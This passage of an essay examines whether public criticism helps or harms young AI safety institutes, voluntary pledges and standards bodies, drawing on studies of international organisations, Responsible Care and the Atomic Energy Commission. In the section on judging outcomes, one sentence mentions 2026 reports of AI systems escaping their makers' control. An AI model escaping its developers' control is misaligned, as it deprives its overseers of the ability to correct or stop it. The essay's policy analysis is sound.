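# Does public criticism strengthen or weaken young AI safety institutions?

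## The institutions, the criticism and how to judge the outcome

AI safety institutions are the public bodies, company promises and technical committees that governments and companies have set up to find and limit the dangers of advanced AI. Most date from 2023 or later, and many have no basis in law. Critics call them weak, captured by the companies they examine, or focused on the wrong dangers. Others agree with much of this but hesitate to say so publicly, because an institution with little support may close before anyone has built a better one.

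The US government's centre for testing AI models shows the difficulty. It sits in the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. One director lasted only days in April 2026 and his replacement a few months. The centre has had no permanent head since. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November, two former officials said, its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings will now change to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring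 the centre prominence and perhaps money.

Suppose a researcher who wants AI models tested properly publishes an accurate article saying that this centre is underfunded, leaderless and silent. One senator can use the article to argue for a larger budget, and another can use it to argue that the government is wasting $10 million a year. The researcher can't control which senator wins the vote.

### Three kinds of institution

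An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to block a release. Britain founded the first after its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more within two years, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India, and says only the British institute has good resources. A government that relies on companies' own tests has no independent knowledge of what the models can do. The UK government gave its institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The American centre, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a different remit. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards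 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and represents US interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

Taxpayers fund these institutes, and where no law sets an institute's place in government, a minister or agency head can rename, shrink or move it without a vote. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, described a plan to transfer three senior officials out of the American centre. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

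A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Before the Bletchley summit, for instance, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the British institute test their newest models ahead of release. Many companies have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Each company bears the burden of keeping its own promise and can end it by announcement. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the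 pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford judges that companies that back out this way face "minimal immediate repercussions".

Standards bodies are the least visible of the three. Their experts, mostly from industry, agree on technical specifications that laws or contracts may then rely on. A committee drafts a text, members comment and vote, and a company that follows the published standard can cite it when a regulator or customer asks for proof of good practice. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Employers mostly pay for the experts' time, while the organisations get their money from membership fees, public grants and the sale of standards. Standards bodies are hard to abolish because they are associations that have worked in other fields for decades, and only their AI committees are young. They are more likely to become irrelevant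 because a committee finishes too late or lawmakers stop referring to its work.

### Why young institutions may be fragile

Most safety institutes lack a statutory footing, meaning that no legislation establishes them or sets their duties or powers. Two American bills from 2026 show what one would look like. The House Science Committee's bill (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of passage. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* has a subtitle on the testing centre under its previous name. A future administration would need Congress to change the law to close a centre established this way, though Congress could still deprive it of funding.

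They also have few defenders. If an institute's warning prevents a disaster, the people it saved never learn of it, so they do not write to their representatives when its budget comes up. The companies that bear the cost of testing notice that cost at once. OpenAI has been among those calling for more money and support for the American centre, even though its models are among those the centre exists to test.

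A new body also has no record to answer critics with. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, can point to crash tests, published data and national standards. Britain's AI institute was six months old when the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies AI and society, judged that the AI institute's approach was "failing to provide appropriate assurance" that AI systems are safe.

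That verdict, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), rested largely on another weakness, the safety institute's dependence on the companies it examines. According to press reports at the time, three of the four major developers had failed to give the institute the pre-release access it had asked for. When a company did open a model, testers could usually only send it prompts through an online interface, without seeing the data used to train it. They also could not be sure that the version they tested was the one the public would get. The dependence remained two years later, when the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observed that safety claims still rested entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators whom the companies selected. Such an institute risks losing access if it presses a company hard,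 but if it does not, it appears to serve the companies' interests.

### The case for criticism and the case for restraint

Both sides are arguing about legitimacy, the belief among people who matter to an institution that its actions are justified. Defenders of criticism say that it exposes faults insiders would rather ignore and puts pressure on them to fix those faults. Wildeford points out that voluntary commitments work through an implicit threat, because a company knows that breaking one may bring public outrage and then government action. The threat is empty if nobody is watching. On this view, critics do part of the institution's work, and asking them to be quiet for its sake removes its only means of enforcement.

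The case for restraint is that criticism can destroy support in weeks, whereas a replacement needs money, scarce technical staff, agreements with companies and perhaps a law. In the meantime, the work stops or shrinks and no other body does it. Wildeford's essay can also be used to argue for restraint. He describes voluntary practice as a stage on the way to law, as in aviation, where airlines' own safety practices later became the foundation of federal rules. A practice that has worked voluntarily gives lawmakers evidence that a rule would be workable, so discrediting it early may also prevent the law that would have followed.

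If a weak institution ends and nothing replaces it, the harm depends on what it was achieving. One reader replied to Wildeford that safety pledges could be worse than useless if they lull the public into a false sense of safety, in which case ending them would do little harm even if nothing replaced them. Rapid AI progress makes a gap in oversight more dangerous but also leaves a weak institution less time to mature, so it does not settle the question. A crisis might also rouse an institution's supporters, which would considerably weaken the case for restraint in criticism.

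### Voice, exit and what critics want

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this subject its basic vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm, an association or a state can leave (exit) or complain in order to improve it (voice). Loyalty makes some of them stay and complain when they could leave. Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. He argued that the shippers who minded most, and would have complained most effectively, had switched to lorries. Their exit deprived the railway of voice, but didn't force it to improve, because public subsidy protected it from the loss of their business.

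Something similar can happen to a safety institute. Companies can exit by withholding their models and staff can exit by resigning, but ordinary citizens have only voice. Some people use both exit and voice. Fortune (2026) reported on a researcher who left Anthropic and wrote publicly that neither his old company nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". His departure drew attention to his complaint, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer internal critic.

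Public critics can have very different aims, and some want to keep the institution and improve it. In 2024, for example, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for laws to let Britain's AI safety institute and other regulators demand access to models and training data and block unsafe releases. It warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that levies on industry might have to pay for this one. Two months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, said that evaluations "are worth investing in" but should not be the sole basis for policy, UKAuthority reported.

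Replacement means putting a different arrangement in the old one's place. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund evaluators, comes close to this, as does Wildeford's hope that binding rules will eventually replace the pledges he supports for now. Abolition means ending the institution without a successor to take over its work. In 2022, Republican politicians demanded the abolition of the disinformation board at the US Department of Homeland Security.

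It also matters whether a critic shares the institution's purpose, which separates friendly critics from opponents even when they use identical words. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and declare that it "is not a safe AI company". They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement itself contains no proposal for repair. The organiser's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), presents it as a challenge to the company's safety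 branding, so its direct target is the company's legitimacy.

Soares seems to want to fix Anthropic. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he describes how the company might behave if it took its leaders' stated beliefs seriously. Verdon almost certainly doesn't want the same thing. A signature is therefore poor evidence of a critic's aims, and readers have to look at what each critic has said elsewhere. Harsh criticism doesn't imply hostility either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) allows that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation demands.

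### Judging what happened

Four questions help to sort out any case in which an institution came under attack:

1. Who said what, and did they want repair, replacement or abolition?
2. What changed, and when?
3. What else could have caused the change?
4. What did the work afterwards?

The dates matter because a change that follows criticism may have another cause. An accident can prompt both the complaints and the reform. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. The White House's interest in the testing centre that autumn may have come more from those reports than from complaints about the centre's missing publications. Elections bring in governments that want to undo their predecessors' projects, budgets shrink for unrelated reasons, and companies drop promises when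 rivals pull ahead. Critics may also target a body because it is already failing, which can make their attacks look like the cause of its collapse. Since criticism tends to peak when things are at their worst, some recovery would often follow anyway.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a lack of change that criticism had no effect. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion in a record share sale the day after the statement against it appeared. That makes a large effect on investors unlikely, but nobody knows what the sale would have raised without the statement. Evidence of influence is stronger when the people who made a decision cite the criticism, when the change matches a specific demand, or when a similar body that escaped criticism stayed as it was. If critics ask for legal powers and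 the government provides a larger budget instead, criticism may have helped, but something else probably shaped the decision.

An institution's name is a bad guide to the work it does afterwards. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. In 2026 the centre still existed but had stopped publishing, which left part of its role unfilled.

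Observers can judge whether a reformed body or a successor is better than what came before by its powers, independence, resources and published output. These four observable signs describe an institution's capacity, or what it is able to do. Its powers include whether it can compel access to a model or stop a release. Its independence depends on who can dismiss its head, who chooses the evaluators and whether it can publish without permission. Resources mean budget and staff, and published output means dated reports on named models that outsiders can check.

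The four signs can conflict. If the American centre's move towards the White House brings it more money and less freedom to publish, it will be richer but not clearly better. Improvement on all four would still not prove that AI had become safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of the products companies build on it. A powerful, independent and well-funded institute could spend years publishing results of the wrong tests.

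## What studies of many organisations have found

The effect of criticism in any single case is open to dispute, because nobody can rerun the case without it. Comparing many organisations, or one organisation's years of heavy criticism with its calmer years, gives slightly better evidence. The best studies of this kind cover US government agencies, chemical companies and international organisations such as the World Bank, rather than AI institutions, and some of their results apply to an AI safety institute much better than others.

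### Two theories of a legitimacy crisis

Most political scientists have assumed that an institution suffers when people stop believing in its right to act. Sommerer, Agné and colleagues (2022), in *Global Legitimacy Crises*, call this the conventional theory. People cooperate freely with an institution they think is justified. Otherwise it has to police or pay them, which is expensive and doesn't produce the ideas and goodwill it also needs. Governments also have less reason to fund a body whose decisions few people respect. A legitimacy crisis, meaning a period of public criticism that is extreme compared with the institution's normal level, should therefore leave it poorer and weaker.

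The budgets of four organisations that scholars agree went through such crises gave early reason to doubt this. The budgets of the European Union, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) all kept growing. The World Bank's rose in almost a straight line for thirty years, even during the mass protests around 2000. Only the World Health Organization (WHO) showed any sign of stagnation.

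Their alternative, activation theory, starts from individual psychology. When an institution violates people's norms, they become angry or anxious, which leads them to look for information and reconsider old judgments. Their reaction spreads to sympathisers and also rouses people who value the institution but had taken it for granted. If these defenders see that the status quo cannot last, they may support reforms they would have ignored in quieter times. Ministers and officials also learn about faults nobody had told them about. As a result, the institution can gain a larger budget or wider powers.

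Both processes can happen in the same crisis and may cancel each other out. Which is stronger should depend on who is angry. Governments that founded or joined an organisation usually have a stake in repairing it, but they also control its money and can leave. The paper concedes that some of its expectations are too general to predict a definite result. This is a weakness, because a theory that allows for growth, decline and no change is hard to refute unless it specifies in advance when each will occur.

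### Thirty-two organisations over thirty-five years

To test the two theories, Sommerer and colleagues chose 32 organisations, about a tenth of those in existence. Half were global and half regional, and they ranged from the United Nations to a fisheries body for the north-west Atlantic. They searched international newswires from 1985 to 2020 for reports that someone had accused, blamed, criticised or protested against one of these organisations. They found more than 6,000 articles and recorded whether each critic was a government and whether they came from a member state.

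A year counted as a crisis if it was among the worst 25% of years in the organisation's own record, excluding years with fewer than three articles. Comparing each organisation with itself makes sense, because NATO attracted 573 critical articles in 1999 alone, while some regional bodies attracted one in 35 years. By this measure, 22 organisations had a total of 109 crisis years and the other ten had none. Criticism peaked around 2000 and rose again after 2016, but showed no steady upward trend.

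These are counts of published criticism, which is only a rough guide to what people believe. The newswires were also all in English, and the political scientist Gonca Oguz Gok points out in Global Policy's *Book Review* that such sources may over-represent the rich, English-speaking world.

The researchers measured capacity by the size of the core budget and staff, by formal authority, and by the number of decisions the organisation issued each year. Formal authority grows when members accept majority voting, hand tasks to an independent secretariat or court, or add policy areas to the mandate. The researchers then tested whether a large rise or fall in any of these measures became more likely in the one to four years after a crisis, allowing for features of the organisation and for trends over time. This part of the work had to leave time for effects to appear after a crisis, so it stopped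 at 2015, and at 2010 for some measures of authority.

Overall, crises had no significant effect on any of the three. Links appeared only when crises were separated by the dominant group of critics, defined as a group that supplied at least three-quarters of the criticism.

| Who was criticising | Budget and staff | Formal authority | Decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly governments | No clear change | Growth after four years, if they were member governments | Fewer within two years |
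| Mostly non-governmental critics | Cuts after two years | No clear change | More after one year |
| Mostly critics from member states | Cuts after one and three years | No clear change | More |
| Mostly critics from outside the membership | No clear change | Losses | No clear change |
| Prominent critics and street protesters together | Cuts in some cases, growth in others | No clear change | More after one and three years |
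| A broad mix of governments and others, inside and outside | Cuts, beginning in the first year | Growth after three years | Fewer after one year, more later |

The last row is the most relevant to young institutions. When criticism came from all sides, organisations tended to lose money first and gain new powers later. The study's proposed explanation is that members react sceptically and cut resources before they agree on reform. An organisation with a large staff and several sources of income can survive those years, but a small one might close before it gains any new powers.

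Crises led by governments had no clear effect on organisations' budgets, which is surprising because governments fund these organisations and might be expected to do the most financial damage. These crises did coincide with a fall in decisions, as at the International Criminal Court after 2013 and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe after 2005. Governments that were attacking these bodies apparently stopped reaching agreement within them.

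The results for street protests were mixed. After the demonstrations around 2000, the World Bank cut staff, while the International Monetary Fund, which faced many of the same protesters, gained staff and money. Some of the difference between organisations came from their rules. Those with majority voting were more likely to gain resources after a crisis, perhaps because a single hostile member couldn't block the decision, and those with broad mandates were more likely to gain formal powers. Organisations that gave campaign groups more access also did somewhat better on powers and decisions, but only after four years.

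### How much weight the results can bear

Sommerer and colleagues found 33 statistically significant links between a type of crisis and growth, and 29 between a type of crisis and decline. The chapter's summary tables give the direction and significance of these effects but not their size, so they don't show, for example, how much of its budget an organisation loses to a crisis.

The study described crises in 16 ways, including combinations with features of the organisation. It tested each description against 22 combinations of outcome, direction and time lag, using two definitions of a large change, which makes about 700 tests. Chance alone would produce roughly 35 links with the expected sign at the 10% significance level in the notes to the tables, or about 18 at the stricter 5% level mentioned in the text. The tests overlap, so this is a crude calculation, but something like a third to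 a half of the 62 links could be noise. The study calls a few findings robust, including the cuts that followed broadly based criticism and the drop in decisions when governments led the attack.

A second reason for caution about the positive results is that international organisations tend to grow anyway. In the data, large increases in budget or staff were about twice as common as large cuts (173 against 89), and large gains in formal authority outnumbered losses by 61 to 11. An organisation that grew after a crisis might therefore have grown without it. The book's preface states that institutions became stronger after a crisis more often than not, which is probably true but is very little evidence that the crisis strengthened them.

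The paper's own case studies support this doubt. The WTO's budget kept rising during the crises the paper identifies in 1998–99 and 2001–05. It grew from about 121 million Swiss francs in 1996 to 197 million in 2019. But the officials and scholars interviewed for the paper attributed the growth to inflation, new members and a heavier workload, and none of them connected it with the protests.

The WTO's budget was also a poor guide to what it could do. The United States complained for years about the WTO's Appellate Body, the panel that hears appeals in trade disputes, and eventually blocked appointments to it. The panel needs three members to operate. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three ended, and the WTO could no longer decide appeals. Although the WTO kept its budget, it lost one of its most important functions because a single powerful critic could veto appointments.

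In other cases, the interviews connected criticism with change. The WTO set up its Public Forum, where outside groups can meet officials, partly because its leaders wanted to be more inclusive and partly to disarm critics. After crises in the UN climate negotiations, some governments created alternative climate bodies. The UN climate secretariat then began coordinating many of the initiatives that had formed around it, a kind of change that would not show up in a budget.

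### The World Health Organization's budget

WHO is the conventional theory's best example, but how well it fits depends heavily on the years examined. Early in their book, Sommerer and colleagues present it as the only one of four cases where growth stalled after a crisis, in the 1990s, and never really recovered. In the later statistical chapter, they describe a downturn soon after another crisis in 2003, followed by a swift recovery. They also cite WHO as an organisation with majority voting whose resources grew after a crisis, at least for a time.

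These accounts are hard to reconcile, but they partly concern different things, and whether WHO became stronger or weaker after criticism depends on the measure. Its staff grew while its core budget was under strain. Its formal authority did not change, and after a longer delay it issued fewer decisions.

Other factors also affected WHO's budget. Rich governments were holding down the regular budgets of several UN agencies in the 1990s, including some that attracted little criticism. WHO's core budget, about $472 million in 2015, also leaves out most voluntary donations, which by then paid for most of its work. Donors often tie these donations to particular diseases, so WHO could do more in total while having less control over its priorities. From the early 2000s, governments also put large sums into separate bodies such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Some governments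 may have preferred a new organisation because they had lost confidence in WHO. If so, criticism moved money within global health without reducing the total, and WHO's core budget would make the damage look worse than it was.

Governments account for about 90% of the criticism of WHO in the data. WHO's worst crisis by far came in 2020, when President Trump attacked its handling of COVID-19 and announced that the United States would leave. The statistical analysis of effects ends in 2015, so it does not cover the effects of that attack.

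### Why young institutions may be different

The 32 organisations are a poor match for an AI safety institute. Sommerer and colleagues chose formal organisations partly because they last, which makes it easier to follow them through a crisis. The average international organisation is about 50 years old. Only one of the 32, the North American Free Trade Agreement's organisation, ended during the period, and it had a replacement. A sample of survivors can show how a crisis changes an organisation's budget, but not how often a crisis ends an organisation.

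Their definition of a crisis is also hard to apply to a new institution. It compares one year's criticism with the institution's usual level, and one founded two years ago doesn't have a usual level yet.

An international organisation also usually has dozens of governments funding it, while a national safety institute has one main funder. In 2011 the United States stopped funding UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which then faced a serious shortfall but still had its other members' contributions. If a national institute's government turns against it, there may be nobody else to pay the staff while its defenders organise.

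Activation theory might still hold for young institutions, but only if they have defenders who notice the attack and have the means to respond. A long-established organisation has governments that negotiated its treaty, officials who made careers in it and groups that depend on its work, while a young AI safety institute has had little time to acquire any of these.

### Which organisations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Some formally dissolved, while others became inactive because they had no money or nobody wanted their services. Scholars had generally assumed that such organisations almost never disappear.

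War and political upheaval explained many of the deaths, especially in the twentieth century. Organisations with worldwide membership and several functions survived better than regional or narrowly specialised ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that this is because a broad organisation can shift its activity when one region or task runs into trouble. In a follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, she again identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

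Her comparison of technical and security bodies bears more directly on AI. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely than others to end. Those that did often ended in peacetime, and governments frequently created a new organisation to do similar work. Security organisations tended to disappear during upheavals, without a successor. She suggests that technical bodies end when members want a restructuring they can't achieve through ordinary reform, whereas security bodies end when the reason for having them has gone. AI safety institutes do technical work, but their supporters often defend them on national security grounds. Her results give some reason to expect governments to replace a closed institute if they still want AI models tested, but the technical nature of its work won't lead to a replacement if they don't.

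Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, distinguished more carefully between death, replacement by a new body and absorption into an existing one. They took a random sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and used survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating what makes an event such as closure more or less likely over time. The only significant predictor of death was the size of the secretariat. Organisations with large staffs were more likely to survive, apparently because staff can resist pressure, find new tasks and look for allies.

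Organisations were more likely to be replaced if they had weaker formal institutions or if their members wanted different things. Flexible treaties made no difference to survival, although governments often negotiate them so that an organisation can adapt to shocks. War between members, economic crisis and shifts in power had no significant effect on whether organisations died. That seems to conflict with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's findings, although the two studies used different samples and methods. Shocks may put organisations in danger, and the number of staff may then determine which ones survive.

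Size may not be the real cause of survival, however. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that powerful states may invest in the organisations they care about, which would make those organisations both large and safe. Hiring another hundred people would then do little to protect an institute whose government had lost interest. Large organisations can die too. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, though major organisations died at a much lower rate than minor ones.

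Members can also endanger an organisation by leaving, which Hirschman calls exit. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that withdraw. But the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival. Many of these powers return, often after the organisation has reformed. Their exit seems to work as a strong form of voice, perhaps because the remaining members want them back and know what they are asking for. A small member that leaves has much less bargaining power.

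An organisation's age has mixed effects. Debre and Dijkstra describe the danger of "infant mortality", in which a young organisation addresses a current problem but never becomes established. An older organisation is less vulnerable to changes in political fashion, though the problem it was built for may have become less pressing.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis examined US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by the close of that period. The risk of termination rose when an agency's opponents gained power. A new government may repeat critics' arguments when it closes an agency it would have closed anyway.

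In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and Lewis started from the idea that politicians can't see directly how good an agency is and have to judge it by occasional, visible failures. A new agency has had little time to fail, and the coalition that created it is usually still in office. In their analysis, the risk of closure rose during an agency's early years and declined later, and pressure on the federal budget added to the risk. If AI institutes follow the same path, most are now reaching the age when they are most at risk of closure, a few years after founding, when the first enthusiasm has worn off and the record is still thin.

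### What criticism does to public confidence

The conventional theory assumes that criticism lowers people's confidence in an institution. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested this assumption in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), using survey experiments with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Some participants read short statements praising or criticising one of five international organisations, attributed to governments, campaign groups or the organisation itself. Others read no statement. The researchers assigned the statements at random, so differences in confidence afterwards could be attributed to what people had read.

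Criticism changed opinions more effectively than praise. Statements from governments and campaign groups also had more effect than the organisation's own. Messages about how the organisation took decisions had about as much effect as messages about how well it performed. Messages changed opinions of the International Monetary Fund, the WTO and the North American trade agreement more often than opinions of the EU and the United Nations, about which people probably already had firmer views.

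This is some of the best evidence for restraint. If the result carries over, a safety institute can't easily repair its reputation by praising itself, and when a friendly critic adds a few kind words to a harsh report, readers may absorb mainly the harsh part. Few people have any opinion of AI safety institutes, so the public could be easy to influence. But the participants read one message in an artificial setting, whereas criticism in public life provokes replies. Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin (2022), in *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance*, describe attacks and endorsements as influencing each other. For example, when Trump moved to take the United States out of WHO, the organisation tried to persuade audiences around the world that it was handling the pandemic well.

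A fall in public confidence also affects an institution only if it influences someone with power over it. Most voters will never hear of the testing centre in the US Commerce Department. The centre depends far more on the opinions of a few dozen legislators, officials and company executives, which the experiments did not measure.

### The chemical industry's promise

No minister can close a voluntary programme, and companies can keep one going on paper long after it has stopped doing any good. The best-studied example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. Public trust in chemical companies collapsed, and the industry expected stricter laws. Canadian producers launched Responsible Care in 1985. The main US trade association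 adopted it in 1988 and required its members to sign up. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and communication with people living nearby. For years, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories have to report their emissions of listed chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, such a programme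 attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work.

Members may have differed from other companies to begin with, so the comparison may be weak evidence of the programme's effect. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods to correct for companies' choice to join, with data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. Weighted by toxicity, emissions from plants owned by participating companies were about 16% higher than those from comparable plants owned by others, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

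In a companion study of industrial accidents, however, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. Accidents had prompted the promise, and they are expensive for the company that has one and very hard to hide. Each member therefore had its own reasons to prevent them, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. A critic who looked only at emissions and a defender who looked only at accidents would have reached opposite conclusions about the programme.

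In the early 2000s the US association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring independent auditors to certify members' management systems. Critics had wanted outside checks for years, but they were not the only cause of the change. The association was also rewriting the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when chemical plants came to be seen as possible targets. The auditors certify that a company has procedures for managing safety and pollution, which is easier to achieve than lower emissions.

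An outside certification programme with many independent supporters can survive criticism and the loss of a prominent supporter. Bexell and colleagues mention the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests. Greenpeace International ended its membership in 2018, but other campaign groups and companies continued to support the council's standards.

### The price of sparing a weak programme

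Critics who leave a weak voluntary programme alone may allow it to reduce support for stricter rules. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz reported experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that might press for environmental laws. Some participants learned that companies had adopted a modest voluntary programme, and the researchers then asked about support for stricter government rules. The programme reduced that support in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined.

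Activists and officials know far more about regulation than most voters do, so one might have expected them to resist. Some may have reasoned that they already had half the benefit and that the rest was not worth fighting for. That can be sensible if the programme delivers what it promises, but with Responsible Care's pollution codes they would have been giving up a law for very little.

This changes the case for restraint, especially for voluntary promises such as those AI companies have made. Staying quiet about a weak promise may protect it, but it can also protect the companies from a law. The experiments do not establish that exposing a weak programme revives the prospect of a law. Legislators may have moved on by then, or the industry may have grown strong enough to stop them. A critic therefore has to judge whether a better rule is achievable, which depends much more on current politics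 than on the programme's faults.

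## Three older public bodies: one replaced, two abolished

Researchers who compare hundreds of organisations can count closures, but they rarely follow what happens to the work afterwards. Three cases, two American and one English, are documented well enough to show who took over from a public body that critics had attacked, and how well the new arrangement worked. None of these bodies was young. The US Atomic Energy Commission lasted 28 years, the US Office of Technology Assessment 23 and England's Audit Commission 32. All three were established by statute, which protected them less than one might expect.

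### A regulator that promoted its own industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator, lists them as building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear energy and protecting the public from its hazards. An AEC official who held up a licence on safety grounds was therefore slowing an industry that the agency was also required to promote.

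Complaints grew during the 1960s as utilities ordered more and larger plants. Critics thought the AEC's rules on radiation limits, reactor safety, the choice of sites and the environment were too lax. A dispute over a single piece of equipment hurt the agency most.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because its fuel has become highly radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel will start to melt. The Environmental Law Reporter (1973), a legal journal, noted that such an accident could conceivably kill and injure hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had tested the system in a full-size reactor. When engineers at the AEC's Idaho site tested it on a small model in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water escaped through the break before it could cool the core. The AEC replied that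 the model was too crude to represent a real plant. In June 1971 it adopted interim criteria that relied heavily on computer calculations and allowed licensing to continue.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 by staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to halt new licences and shut down the eleven plants then running. Some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared its technical doubts but not its alarming language. Then a licensing board said it didn't know enough about emergency cooling to approve new applications. Opponents of other plants could now raise the same objection, so the AEC called a single national hearing.

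The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973, with about six months of sessions. Ford and Kendall (1974), who presented the Union's case, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union did the technical work. AEC employees also made up the board that heard the evidence. Under questioning, several engineers from AEC laboratories admitted that they were less confident in the calculations than the agency had said it was.

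In December 1973 the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal cladding around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and it required more cautious calculations. But it refused to shut the plants, and a federal appeals court upheld a refusal of that kind (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The critics had won a modest change to the rules. The damage to the AEC's legitimacy was much greater, because the public had watched it act as advocate, expert and judge in the same case.

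### One law to end it and replace it

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attacks on the AEC's regulation had become so strong by 1974 that Congress decided to abolish the agency. The energy crisis probably mattered as much. President Nixon had proposed splitting the AEC in June 1973, largely because he wanted one agency to run research on every form of energy, and the Arab oil embargo that October made the matter urgent. Supporters of nuclear power also had a reason to accept a separate regulator, since a licence was more useful if it came from a body the public trusted. Critics and supporters could therefore vote for the same bill while hoping for different results.

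The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and established the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Environmental Law Reporter, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*). President Ford signed it on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975, according to the official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). A second new agency took over the AEC's research and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC with their files and unfinished cases, so reactor inspections continued without interruption.

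Because the NRC kept the old regulator's staff, it also kept many of their habits. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged safety system cables. The following year an NRC engineer, Robert Pollard, publicly resigned over what he considered unsafe plants and joined the Union of Concerned Scientists. Critics had won the separation they wanted but now complained that the new regulator resembled the old one.

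### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

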